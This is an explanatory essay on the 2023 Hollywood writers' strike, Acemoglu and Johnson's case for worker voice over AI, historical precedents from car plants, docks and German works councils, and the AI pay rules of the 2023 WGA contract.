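# Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike and workers' say over AI

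## The strike and what Acemoglu and Johnson said was at stake

In the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, US film and television writers stopped work for 148 days. It was one of the first large labor disputes over generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content from patterns in its training data. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued during the strike that its outcome would help decide whether such software replaces knowledge workers or assists them. They had just written *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gains from new technology, and in 2024 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson.

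The strikers belonged to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions, West and East, that represent US screenwriters. The WGA negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming companies. Every three years they renegotiate the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the industry-wide contract that sets minimum pay and conditions. Talks failed in spring 2023, and about 11,500 writers went on strike on 2 May. The strike ended on 27 September.

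Most of the writers' demands concerned money and staffing: a larger share of streaming revenue, better residuals (payments for the later reuse of a film or episode) and minimum numbers for writers' rooms, the teams that plot and draft a series. These issues were "not exactly compelling picket-sign fodder", as Jake Coyle (2023) put it in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles*, a report for the Associated Press, but AI was.

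### How AI became a strike issue

Not long before the strike, AI had been "practically a non-issue" in Hollywood's labor talks, according to KCRW's *Screenwriter Billy Ray*. The WGA did have a small committee on AI. John Lopez, a writer and producer who joined it, recalled in Disconnect's *The act of writing is not typing* (2023) that the discussion was "a little bit theoretical" until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Committee members then experimented with ChatGPT and rival chatbots, shared what they found, and took the case to the guild's senior leaders, who had to fit a new demand into an already full bargaining list.

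They argued that if the contract ignored AI, studios could do as they liked for three years, and the guild would be bargaining against established practice in the next round. The studios said it was too early to deal with AI and preferred to wait until 2026, Coyle reported.

The guild's opening position was close to a ban on AI. Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry* set out the demands in the strike's first week. The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, treatments and other writing that earn a writer pay and credit. It also wanted to prevent AI text from counting as "source material", meaning an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts. The article said AI posed no serious threat to screenwriters, "at least not yet".

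Lopez feared that studios would use AI as an excuse to lower pay, even if AI wrote poor scripts. This worried him at least as much as competition from the software. He told Disconnect that a studio could generate a script, hand it to a writer and pay only for a rewrite. Screenwriters who take over a weak script often start again from page one, so the writer would do the full job for part of the fee.

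AI gained attention on the picket lines faster than the committee had expected. Three days into the strike, the Associated Press published *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike* (2023). By the end, the AI demand, which had looked like a lesser one, had become "an existential rallying cry", in Coyle's words. It helped prolong the final week of talks because both sides found it hard to write contract language for software that was changing so quickly. The settlement restricted how studios could use AI but did not ban it.

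### The May article: who controls the software

Acemoglu and Johnson published *The writers’ strike is partly about AI. They’re right to worry* in the Los Angeles Times on 5 May 2023, when the strike was three days old. They treated the dispute as one about control. Either the studios, which own the capital, could use AI to replace writers and tilt the balance of power, or the software would "remain a tool under the control of workers". They called the writers' demand for the second outcome "entirely reasonable".

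This reflected a distinction from their book. "Machine intelligence" is the goal of building software that mimics what people do, and Acemoglu and Johnson thought Silicon Valley's pursuit of it had become "a dangerous obsession". They proposed "machine usefulness" instead, the idea that computers should mainly extend what people can do. In Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), Acemoglu gave the example of the calculator, which is useful without being intelligent.

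The distinction matters for wages, as Acemoglu explained in the same interview with a joke about the factory of the future. The factory has two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but the man's marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker adds, is close to zero. In a simple market model, marginal productivity determines pay. A studio in which one writer glanced over a machine's drafts for twenty series would likewise have very high output per writer and no reason to hire another. Tools that let a writer do more or better work raise marginal productivity, and with it the demand for writers.

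Acemoglu also worried about what he called "so-so" technology, automation that displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. His example was automated customer service, which saves firms a little money, shifts the trouble onto callers and satisfies nobody.

Neither economist asked for AI development to stop. The Los Angeles Times article rejects that course, and Acemoglu later said in Pitchfork Economics' *Power, Progress, and Technology with Daron Acemoglu* that he and Johnson "never call for any slowdown in innovation", only for a change in its direction. Acemoglu did, however, support a short slowdown himself. Speaking only for himself in Stephanomics' *The Key to Making AI a Benefit, Not a Hazard* (2023), he said he had been an early signatory of the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He did not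 share the fears about superintelligent AI expressed in the letter, but signed to help build a coalition for taking some time. He thought a six-month delay would do humanity almost no harm, while a wrong turn might be irreversible.

What the two authors did ask for in the Los Angeles Times came to four measures:

- The federal government should fund research into technology that complements human workers, and should commit to buying the results in fields such as education and health care. They credited this pairing of research money and guaranteed demand with American leadership in antibiotics, jet aircraft and semiconductors.
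- People whose images AI companies take from the internet should be able to form voluntary "data unions", and lawsuits should stop companies from using the images without permission or payment.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, should update its guidelines to prevent the most intrusive surveillance of workers. This would not need a vote in Congress.
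- Congress should abolish payroll taxes, which make people more expensive to hire, and raise the money from corporate profits and by closing loopholes for private equity funds.

On Pitchfork Economics, Acemoglu roughly estimated that a company pays an extra 25% or more in tax when it hires a worker, and about 5% when it buys a machine for the same task.

None of the four involves collective bargaining, although the article is about a strike. The data union comes closest, but it would organize people as suppliers of data, whatever their jobs, and would have no say over how a studio commissions a script. The article mentions labor unions only when it remarks that electricity spread slowly enough for them to demand higher pay. Acemoglu and Johnson also worried more about low-wage workers than about writers. Better educated and better resourced workers, they wrote, would "probably figure some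 of this out for themselves," while low-wage workers at companies such as Amazon already faced closer surveillance and a harder pace because of new technology.

Acemoglu and Johnson were interested in organized labor. In interviews that spring and summer, Acemoglu kept returning to worker voice, meaning a say for workers in how their employer chooses and uses technology. He counted it among the countervailing powers, the organized forces that can check employers and technology companies, along with competition and government regulation. But he doubted that existing unions could provide it. "I don't think the old model of unions is going to work anymore," he told Democracy Paradox in May, and on Stephanomics in June he left open what would replace it. He acknowledged that policy was the book's "weakest point", since nobody had a sure solution.

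### The August article: low road and high road

By August, three months into the strike, Acemoglu and Johnson had shifted their emphasis. They wrote their second article with Austin Lentsch, a policy fellow at MIT's Blueprint Labs. Project Syndicate published it under a title that states its thesis, *The Hollywood Writers’ AI Fight Is Everyone’s Fight*. In the full text, which Diplomatic Courier carried on 8 August, the three call bargaining power and the creation of new tasks for workers "the two pillars of shared prosperity". Productivity can rise without either, but workers then see little of the gain.

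The three authors described a choice between two roads. The low road is to "just automate everything you can", so that producers make more shows for less money, with fewer writers, actors and other staff. The authors conceded that this might be profitable in the short term. On the high road, creative artists use AI as a tool to help with research and develop ideas, and writers become more productive and earn more. The authors thought producers would feel "an obvious temptation" to take the low road, and that much depended on whether workers had a voice in the decision.

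Acemoglu and Johnson argued that screenwriters were facing a problem that all knowledge workers would soon face, most of them without a union. Hollywood's creative workers were "uniquely well-organized and powerful", so if even they could not shape how employers used AI, less organized workers would have even less chance. For this reason, Acemoglu and Johnson suggested that the strike might matter more than the struggles for union recognition at Ford and General Motors, on which they based much of their historical account.

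This reasoning is sound for a defeat but weaker for a victory. A weak group's win can encourage stronger groups, but a win by an unusually strong group does little to change the prospects of the rest unless it gives them a model to copy. Acemoglu and Johnson hoped the WGA would provide that model by showing that unions could steer technology toward supporting creativity as well as raise wages. At least some strikers saw themselves similarly. In Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*, one of them said after the settlement that writers had felt like "the canary in the coal mine" for workers across the country.

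The August article also fits poorly with what Acemoglu and Johnson had said in the spring. In May they said that educated workers would mostly look after themselves, and Acemoglu was telling interviewers that the old union model was probably outdated. In August they placed the hopes of "all workers" on the WGA, an old union of educated workers. The positions are compatible if the WGA was a rare case in which the old model still worked. But Acemoglu and Johnson did not explain the shift, and the article does not repeat their four proposals from May.

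Acemoglu discussed the strike again in a 24 August podcast. According to the producer's summary in Metis Strategy's *Power and Progress* (2023), he presented the strike as a defense against generative AI but remained optimistic that the technology could be a "job helper" with real benefits for future writers.

Johnson was closer to the strike. He was a guest on Strike Talk, a podcast that the screenwriter Billy Ray and the producer Todd Garner made for the trade publication Deadline, in the show's third week. In July he and his MIT team helped Ray produce an episode in which Ray interviewed ChatGPT. The episode was meant to highlight the threat to writers' and actors' jobs, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Deadline's Strike Talk Podcast with Billy Ray* (2023). By then Johnson was helping one side make its case, which is relevant to the article he signed eleven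 days later.

### Does the argument need AI to write badly?

Acemoglu and Johnson's August article relied partly on a testable premise, that predicting the next word in a sentence was unlikely to produce "superior artistic output", even if language models could write "mediocre sitcoms". Many writers agreed. Lopez told Disconnect that the models tended toward "the bland, the median", while the job in Hollywood was often to push against that.

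In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared writers with graduate training in creative writing to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 expert and lay readers judged the passages in pairs without knowing which was which. When the models worked from prompts alone, the experts clearly preferred the human writing, while lay readers were divided. The experts' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower values favor the humans.

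The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, or trained it further, on the complete works of individual authors. Experts reversed their earlier preference and now favored the machine's passages, modestly for quality (an odds ratio of 1.87) and strongly for fidelity to the author's style (8.16). Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the human work of making the raw output publishable.

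So the premise held for chatbots as most people used them in 2025, but failed once a model was fine-tuned on the right books. That model still worked by predicting the next word, so it is hard to maintain that the method itself rules out good prose. However, the experiment tested only brief imitations of existing styles, which are far from a screenplay with a plot to sustain for a hundred pages. Lopez also counts as writing the changes made on set and in the editing room, when two scenes that worked on paper stop making sense side by side, and the study did not test that. Even so, newer models are stronger than the ones Chakrabarty and colleagues tested, and a union would be unwise to base its position on the assumption that models will stay mediocre.

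Acemoglu, Johnson and Lentsch used the premise that machine scripts are dull to show that the low road would hurt studios as well as writers. A studio that dropped its writers would save money for a while and then lose its audience, so a union that prevented this would also help the owners. This part of the argument weakens as machine scripts improve, because the interests of studios and writers then overlap less.

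The case for giving workers a say over AI mostly holds whether AI writes badly or well. Lopez's rewriting trap needs only a poor AI draft and a lower rate for fixing it. If the text is good, the studio can save money, and someone has to decide who gets the savings. Acemoglu's general position also doesn't depend on machines being worse than people. On Stephanomics, he saw "nothing wrong" with machines taking over what they truly do better, as long as employers created better tasks for people at the same time. For screenwriters, it is hard to say what those tasks would be, and "research and the development of new ideas" is a weak answer if the software can also write the scene.

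Better AI also makes the main objection stronger. Coyle reported that after the settlement Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, wrote that banning tools which make organizations more productive meant "consigning ourselves to stagnation". The objection doesn't apply to Acemoglu and Johnson's position, because they wanted writers to use AI and to have a say in how. It has more force against the guild's opening demand that AI write no literary material at all.

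AI that wrote well would most damage the writers' ability to get a voice in the first place. A strike works because the employer cannot get the work elsewhere. In 2023 the studios could not get usable scripts from software, and the writers were able to stay out for 148 days. If software could have supplied those scripts, the same walkout would have cost the studios much less. That is a stronger reason for the guild's refusal to wait until 2026 than any its committee could have been sure of at the time.

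## The precedents: car factories, docks and works councils

Acemoglu, Johnson and Lentsch did not expect studios to share the gains from AI voluntarily. Their August 2023 article gives two conditions for shared prosperity, new tasks for workers and bargaining power, and supports them with one precedent, the car industry. Acemoglu cited the docks of the US West Coast, German works councils and Nordic wage bargaining as other precedents in an interview with Kathryn Zickuhr shortly before *Power and Progress* came out (*In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*).

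### Why higher productivity is not enough

Many economists and technologists believe that higher productivity raises wages. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) call this the "productivity bandwagon". They object that employers hire according to marginal productivity, which can stay flat or fall while average output per worker rises.

Suppose a studio's ten writers make 20 episodes a year, and the studio then buys software that lets five writers make those 20 episodes. Average output doubles, from two episodes per writer to four. But if the studio doesn't need more than 20 episodes, a sixth writer adds nothing, and five people lose their jobs. The other five have little power to press for a raise, since the studio could replace any of them with a former colleague.

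The ten jobs could survive if viewers wanted 40 episodes, perhaps because the software had made them cheaper, or if the software created a new kind of work that needed writers. Either would raise demand for writers and push their pay up somewhat. How the studio and the writers split the rest of the gain would still depend on bargaining power, which is why Acemoglu and Johnson want both conditions.

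Acemoglu and Johnson's example of so-so automation is the supermarket self-checkout. Customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do, but groceries become little cheaper and people don't buy more food, so the savings create few jobs elsewhere.

Acemoglu's broadest evidence is the Industrial Revolution. He told Zickuhr that for its first 80 or 90 years, British workers gained little in real income while their hours lengthened and their living conditions got worse. Wages rose later, after workers won unions and the vote and after technology began to increase what they could do. He thinks both conditions held for about three decades after the Second World War and weakened after 1980.

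### Car factories: new tasks first, the union later

According to Diplomatic Courier, a few thousand American workers built about 2,500 vehicles in 1899. By 1929 the car industry employed more than 400,000 people and made about 4.5 million cars a year, of which Ford and General Motors (GM) made 1.5 million each. Output per worker rose from at most about one vehicle a year to about eleven. The number of jobs multiplied even though machines had taken over a good deal of the work.

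The three authors attribute the growth in jobs to the new tasks that came with mass production, such as preparing materials, maintaining machines and coordinating operations. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson add design, technical and clerical work. These tasks were real, but the figures do not separate their effect from that of demand. Output grew about 1,800-fold in thirty years, which would have required far more workers even if they had all done old tasks. Television cannot grow on that scale, because viewers have only so many hours to watch it.

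Car workers gained bargaining power later. In the winter of 1936–37, they occupied GM plants in a sit-down strike, which Acemoglu and Johnson call a key step toward union recognition, better conditions and higher pay. They say decades of rapid wage growth followed, helped by continual training that prepared workers for new tasks. By their figures, car production in the 1960s was double that of the 1920s, the four largest manufacturers employed 1.3 million people, and the inflation-adjusted profits of GM and Ford were about five times higher than in earlier decades.

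The rise in employment is an unreliable measure of how many jobs new tasks created. If production doubled while employment more than tripled, each worker was making fewer cars than in 1929, about seven a year instead of eleven. Cars had become more complicated, which may explain part of the drop. The two employment counts may also differ in scope, since the earlier one covers an industry and the later one covers four large companies, whose payrolls could include work that the earlier count left out.

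The article also gives no wage figures and no comparison with a car industry that lacked a union. It makes a plausible case that a strong union was compatible with growth in jobs and profits. It is harder to tell from the article whether the union caused the shared prosperity or won its members a good share of a boom that would have happened anyway.

For the writers, the order of events matters more than the exact numbers. Carmakers created the new tasks for their own reasons, decades before they recognized a union, and the union then bargained over the proceeds. Acemoglu and Johnson hoped the WGA would influence which tasks would exist, which is harder. The nearest parallel among car workers is one Acemoglu described to Zickuhr. He said the United Auto Workers sometimes got GM to pair automation with new machinery that helped workers, new job titles and related training. But he added that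 this depended on a few far-sighted leaders, who faced opposition inside their union, and that others did not always repeat it.

### The docks: a share of the gains, and fewer dockers

Until the late 1950s, dockers loaded most international cargo piece by piece, in barrels, bales and crates. Containers and cranes threatened most of those jobs. Acemoglu told Zickuhr that the West Coast union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), chose to reshape the work instead of blocking the machines. He said this led to "more employment and higher wages".

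The union's bargain, recorded in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), gave employers the right to change working methods, use labor-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". Employers had to discuss crew sizes with the union when they introduced a new method, but if the two sides disagreed, employers could impose their own number during the dispute procedure.

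In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund, on top of $1.5 million already in hand, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed registered dockers a minimum weekly income if mechanization cut their hours, but not if a slump in trade did, and it supported early retirement. The employers could hold back up to $13,650 for each day dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement.

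This was close to the opposite of worker voice, because the ILWU sold its control over working methods for money and job security. A few years later the union did change which technology employers used, by demanding more machines. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) recounts the episode from histories by Lincoln Fairley, once the union's research director, and Marc Levinson. The union complained that employers were raising productivity by working men harder without buying machines. In 1963 it demanded faster mechanization, but the shipping lines balked at the expense. In June 1965 an arbitration ruling ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches.

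Acemoglu was right about wages but, judging by Fairley's figures, wrong about employment. The number of registered West Coast dockers fell 10%, from 16,002 in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970. The fall was far steeper over the longer run. The labor historian Peter Cole said in Jacob Remes's *Peter Cole on his new book, Dockworker Power* (2019) that the San Francisco Bay Area had fewer than 20% of the dockers it had before containers. Cole also said that no West Coast docker lost his job because of containers. The workforce shrank because employers did not replace people who left. In Durban, South Africa, where dockers were weaker, employers fired half of them, although Cole considers apartheid a major reason too.

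The agreement may still have saved jobs compared with resistance, which is a milder version of Acemoglu's claim. The East and Gulf Coast union fought automation, and its registered workforce fell by 35% in the same decade, from 27,998 to 18,197. But trade with Asia was growing fast and would have favored the Pacific ports whatever their union did. Resistance also won the eastern dockers a guaranteed annual income. Levinson (2012) notes in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that a tax on containers was still paying for it in New York in 2005.

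Levinson also describes how many of the new tasks that containers created went to other people, which the ILWU had not foreseen. Clerks with computers took over loading plans and cargo checks, while warehouses and repair shops moved miles inland. The union has fought over such work ever since, including in a 2012 strike by a few hundred office workers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. New tasks help a group of workers only if that group gets to do them, and the first of the two conditions doesn't account for this.

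### The "Catch 22"

The dockers' high pay raises a difficulty that Acemoglu described to Zickuhr as a "Catch 22". A union that only demands higher wages gives employers a stronger reason to automate.

Suppose software that costs $100,000 a year can do one employee's job. The employer keeps the employee at a salary of $90,000. The union then wins a raise to $110,000, and the employer can save $10,000 a year by switching to the software. If the employer switches and the employee's next best job pays $80,000, the employee loses $30,000 a year and the employer gains $10,000. Together they are $20,000 worse off, because the software costs $100,000 and frees up labor worth only $80,000 elsewhere.

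Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) model this kind of loss in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. They define a rent as pay above what a worker could get elsewhere, excluding any premium for scarce skills or unpleasant conditions. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, a norm of fairness, or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. Because rents make some jobs expensive, firms automate those jobs first, including some where the machine costs more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere.

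The two economists tested the model on US data from 1980 to 2016, covering 500 demographic groups and 49 industries, according to *Study*, an MIT News report (Dizikes, 2026). They estimated rents from signs like how much pay people lose when laid off and how rarely they quit. Workers displaced by automation had, on average, held jobs that paid about 35% more than their time was worth elsewhere. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages suffered most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, among people who had done well for their education and background.

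They estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, with lost rents making up 10 of those 52 percentage points. The cost savings from automation should have raised total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by 3% over the whole period. But "you can reduce costs while reducing productivity," Acemoglu told Dizikes, and the loss of good jobs to machines that brought little benefit wiped out 60–90% of that gain.

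These results support the Catch 22, with some reservations. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured rents from all sources, not just unions, and their data end before generative AI. They also assumed that rents are fixed and that firms choose technology alone. They note an exception, in which workers and firms bargain efficiently by settling jobs and pay together. In the invented example above, if the union could bargain over the software as well as the salary, both sides would prefer a salary of $95,000 and no software, because the employer would pay $5,000 less and the employee would earn $15,000 more.

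Acemoglu proposes a similar solution. He wants unions to work with employers on technology and steer it toward uses that help workers. His model is the Nordic countries, where unions care whether firms invest and stay productive because they bargain for whole industries, many of which depend on exports. He gave Zickuhr no figures for the Nordic case. Researchers have studied Germany much more closely.

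### What German workers' rights did to technology

German workers can have a say through works councils and company supervisory boards. Employees may elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, and employers must consult it about new technology. The council can block dismissals unless a labor court overrules it, and it decides jointly with the employer on matters such as working hours and monitoring. It has no mandate to negotiate wages. Some companies must also give workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives.

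Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied what works councils do when robots arrive. Their sample had 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, some of which had installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each worker in those plants with a similar worker in a plant without robots, and either both plants had a works council or neither did. They followed the pairs from four years before the robots arrived to three years after.

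Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs, but only where there was a works council. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those in routine manual jobs, leaving their wages about 3.5% higher than they would otherwise have been. Findeisen and colleagues acknowledge in a later summary that office and other non-production staff bore part of the cost through smaller raises.

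Plants with works councils were no less likely to adopt robots. They bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterward. The share of their workers in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher than in plants without councils, and the gap widened to about 15 points while the robots were being installed. This fits the theory well, because an employer who cannot easily dismiss workers has little reason to buy a mediocre robot that merely replaces them, but can still gain from one that makes the plant much more productive.

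Workers have to set up works councils themselves, however, and they do so more often in large, productive plants that pay well. Findeisen and colleagues matched plants by size and checked that workers' careers had followed similar paths before the robots arrived, but good management could still account for some of the difference. Research on software, which is closer to the writers' situation, also provides contrary evidence. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?*, found that workplaces with councils had less digital technology overall, and more of it only where many jobs were physically demanding. Councils may therefore favor technology that reduces physical strain and be warier of other kinds.

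The effect of giving workers board seats is easier to isolate. Until August 1994, every new German stock corporation, apart from some small family-owned ones, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. A reform then dropped the rule for new companies with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies founded shortly before the reform with companies founded shortly after. The two groups differed little except in whether the rule applied to them.

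Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. Their estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and their main comparisons ruled out a gain of more than 4%. Owners also did not hold back investment for fear that workers would capture the returns. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital per worker, and an earlier version of the study found that they outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled labor.

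Giving workers a say in decisions therefore does not necessarily drive investment away, and it can change what employers invest in. It may not raise pay, however, and a minority of board seats evidently does not. Neither study counted new tasks, which are what Acemoglu and Johnson most want from worker voice, although the extra training may be a sign that some were created.

Findeisen and colleagues also found that works councils protected jobs only where employers could easily replace the workers. Where labor was scarce, employers kept their workers anyway. A union that relies on strikes is strongest when its members are hard to replace, whereas German law guarantees workers their rights even when a machine makes them replaceable.

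### Should workers want more work?

David Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, argues in *AI, automation and the lightening of work* (2024) that Acemoglu and Johnson want to preserve work when they could be trying to reduce it. He agrees with much of *Power and Progress*, including its account of so-so automation and its call for stronger worker organization. But he says AI could shorten working hours and take over drudgery, and he points out that the book's long list of reforms does not include a cut in working time. He contrasts this with John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction of a fifteen-hour week. He also thinks workers may need to own the technology as well as advise on it.

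Acemoglu had explained to Zickuhr a year earlier why he puts work first, while arguing against a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He thought politicians would promise it and never deliver it, and that even if they delivered it, a few technology billionaires would keep all the status while everyone else lived on what he called crumbs. He also said that people need to contribute to society and be seen to contribute, which would be very hard without work.

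That is a reasonable case against a society in which most people have no job. It is a much weaker case against a four-day week, which would leave people with work, colleagues and standing, so Spencer's criticism holds here. Only Acemoglu's doubt about politics applies to the shorter week too, because employers do not usually reduce working hours unprompted either.

In the invented studio, Spencer's solution would be for all ten writers to stay on at full pay and work half the hours, still producing 20 episodes. But the studio would save nothing on salaries and would have to pay for the software, so it would agree only if the writers could force it to. Shorter hours remove the need for new tasks, but winning them depends entirely on bargaining power. The West Coast dockers' fund, which promised pay for hours lost to machines, was a small step toward shorter hours at full pay, and it took one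 of the strongest unions in the country to win it.

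## What the 2023 contract says about AI and how it changes a studio's choices

The West Coast dockers traded their control over working methods for money. In 2023 the writers did something closer to the reverse, using pay rules to influence how studios work. Their contract lets studios use AI but removes much of the savings from using it. The AI terms form a new Article 72 of the MBA and fill about three pages of the Memorandum of Agreement that the WGA (2023) posted after the strike. They took effect on 25 September 2023 and ran until 1 May 2026.

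### The AI terms

Under Article 72, AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer", and nothing it produces counts as literary material. This is weaker than the ban the guild first demanded. A studio may generate as many scripts with AI as it likes, but it can't use them to reduce the pay or credit of the writers it then hires. Some accounts overstate the deal. In The Guardian's *How Hollywood writers triumphed over AI*, Adam Conover, a comedian who served on the guild's negotiating committee, said studios "cannot use AI to write scripts" or to edit a script that a writer has finished, but Article 72 bans neither.

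The main rules apply when a studio gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The studio must disclose that AI produced the text. It can't treat the text as assigned material, which would lower the writer's fee, or as source material, which would affect the credit. It also can't use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", such as payments for sequels, which the writer of an original story can keep after selling the script.

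The contract leaves some doubt about whether companies must disclose text that is only partly AI-written. The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence*, says they must. But Article 72 mentions only material that AI "produced", so a studio could argue that it need not disclose a draft that an executive wrote with a chatbot's help.

Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. Their work then counts as literary material and earns the usual pay and credit. A company can't require a writer to write with a program like ChatGPT, but it can require software that does not write, such as a plagiarism checker.

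According to Brookings, the guild had also demanded that studios not train AI on scripts covered by the contract. It didn't get this. Article 72 only preserves writers' right to argue in future that such training needs their permission, although TechFinitive's *Hollywood writers beat AI* reported that the deal lets them protect their work from it. The companies also reserved their own legal rights, and the two sides still disagreed about training when the contract came up for renewal.

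Finally, if the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI in developing and producing films and series. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements. The guild can ask questions and object, but Article 72 gives it no power to stop a plan.

### The price of rewriting an AI script

Article 72 gives as an example the case John Lopez had feared, in which a studio pays only a rewrite fee for work on an AI-generated script. The table uses the minimum fees in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* for a film that cost at least $5 million. These fees are from the contract's first period, which ended on 1 May 2024.

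| Minimum fee | If the AI script counted as a first draft | Under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | $42,653 | – |
| Screenplay | – | $95,951 |
| Extra for working without assigned material | – | $21,328 |
| Total | $42,653 | $117,279 |

The studio saves none of the $74,626 it hoped to save. The writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay, no matter how much of the AI draft survives. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the script, that person gets the $42,653 rewrite fee, and the first writer's version counts when the two divide the credit.

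The extra $21,328 comes from a rule in the WGA's 2020 contract, most of which remained in force. A writer working for the minimum earns more if the studio supplies no novel, play, treatment (a prose outline) or story to work from. Without Article 72, a studio could have generated a story with AI to avoid that payment.

The same principle applies in television. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated story for an hour of prime-time drama and asks for a teleplay, or television script, it owes the writer at least $43,862 for story and teleplay together. The minimum for the teleplay alone is $28,858.

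The contract has another new rule that isn't in the worked example. A screenwriter paid up to twice the minimum for a first draft must also get a paid rewrite, worth at least $42,653. Article 72 treats the person who rewrites an AI script as its first writer, so that person should presumably get the guaranteed rewrite too.

Brookings argues that equal pay changes the studios' incentives. Studios can still gain from AI if it improves a script or gets it finished sooner, but they no longer save money by giving a writer a poor AI draft. This makes equal pay a good way to discourage what Acemoglu calls so-so automation. An AI script so weak that the writer has to start over saves no work, and the studio's only gain from it was the lower fee.

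The rule protects minimum pay, however, and established screenwriters earn far more than the minimum. Suppose a writer usually charges $400,000 for an original screenplay and $150,000 for a rewrite. A studio could offer $150,000 to rewrite an AI script and still comply, because the minimum is $117,279. The writer would have to resist the cut alone. The minimum matters a great deal to less established writers. Brookings reports that half of television writers were earning it in the years before the strike, up from a third in 2013–14.

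Studios can also hire screenwriters by the week, for at least $6,941 in the first period. Weekly pay doesn't depend on what the writer starts from. If an AI draft shortened a fifteen-week job to five weeks, the studio would save about $69,000. But it could lose that saving if it set a delivery date, because the contract would then treat the job as flat-fee work.

The larger difficulty is that Article 72 sets a writer's pay only when a studio hires one. Before the deal, a studio could have saved money by combining AI with a cheap rewrite. Now AI with a writer costs as much as a writer alone, so a studio can save much only by using AI without a writer. This is a version of Acemoglu's "Catch 22", in which protecting workers' pay makes replacing them more attractive.

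In 2023, studios had little reason to film a purely machine-written script, because such scripts were poor. Doing so also carried a legal risk. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only human creations, so a studio might be unable to stop others from copying the script. Neither obstacle is part of the contract, and machine-written scripts have been getting better as models improve.

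### Why the writers' room matters

In television, the contract requires studios to hire writers, under rules that don't mention AI. The guild wanted these rules because streaming companies had cut writers' rooms from around a dozen people to as few as three or four.

Once a company orders a season, it must employ at least three writers if the season has up to six episodes, five if it has seven to twelve, and six if it has thirteen or more. These numbers include the showrunner, the head writer who runs the series. Each writer gets at least 20 weeks' work, or as long as the writers' room lasts if that is shorter.

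For an eight-episode series with a 20-week room, two writer-producers would cost $170,480 each and two staff writers $95,460 each at the first period's minimum rates. The four together would cost about $532,000, on top of the showrunner's pay and the fees for scripts. Under the AI terms alone, the studio could have dropped all four and paid the showrunner in full to turn AI drafts into episodes. The staffing rule requires the studio to hire them even if a fifth writer adds almost nothing because of software.

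On most streaming and pay-television dramas shot in the United States and Canada, the contract also requires the showrunner and two writers from the writers' room to stay on during production, for 20 weeks or until filming ends. This keeps writers employed to make changes on set, which would be harder to hand over to a chatbot.

But the staffing rules don't apply when a single writer, or a single team, writes every episode. Some showrunners already prefer to work this way, and AI could make it practical for many more. In the example, the studio would save the $532,000, and the lone writer would collect the script fees for all eight episodes, at least $350,896 at prime-time rates. The studio can't force the writer to use AI, but with that much money at stake it may not need to, and the other four writers would have no say.

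The rules also do little for beginners. Danny Tolli, a television writer, told Brookings that AI could "completely destroy the ladder" by which newcomers learn to run a series. In a season of six episodes or fewer, all three guaranteed jobs go to the showrunner and writer-producers. In longer seasons, only two or three of the guaranteed jobs are open to junior writers. Film writers have no staffing minimum.

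### What studios can still do

Conover worried that a studio might generate a 100,000-word novel and pay a writer the lower fee for adapting it. Article 72 deals with this by excluding unpublished AI text from source material and forbidding companies to publish such text to get around the rule. It doesn't clearly cover an AI novel that an unconnected person publishes and a studio then buys. Such a book would probably count as source material, which would lower the minimum fee by $21,328 and affect the writer's credit.

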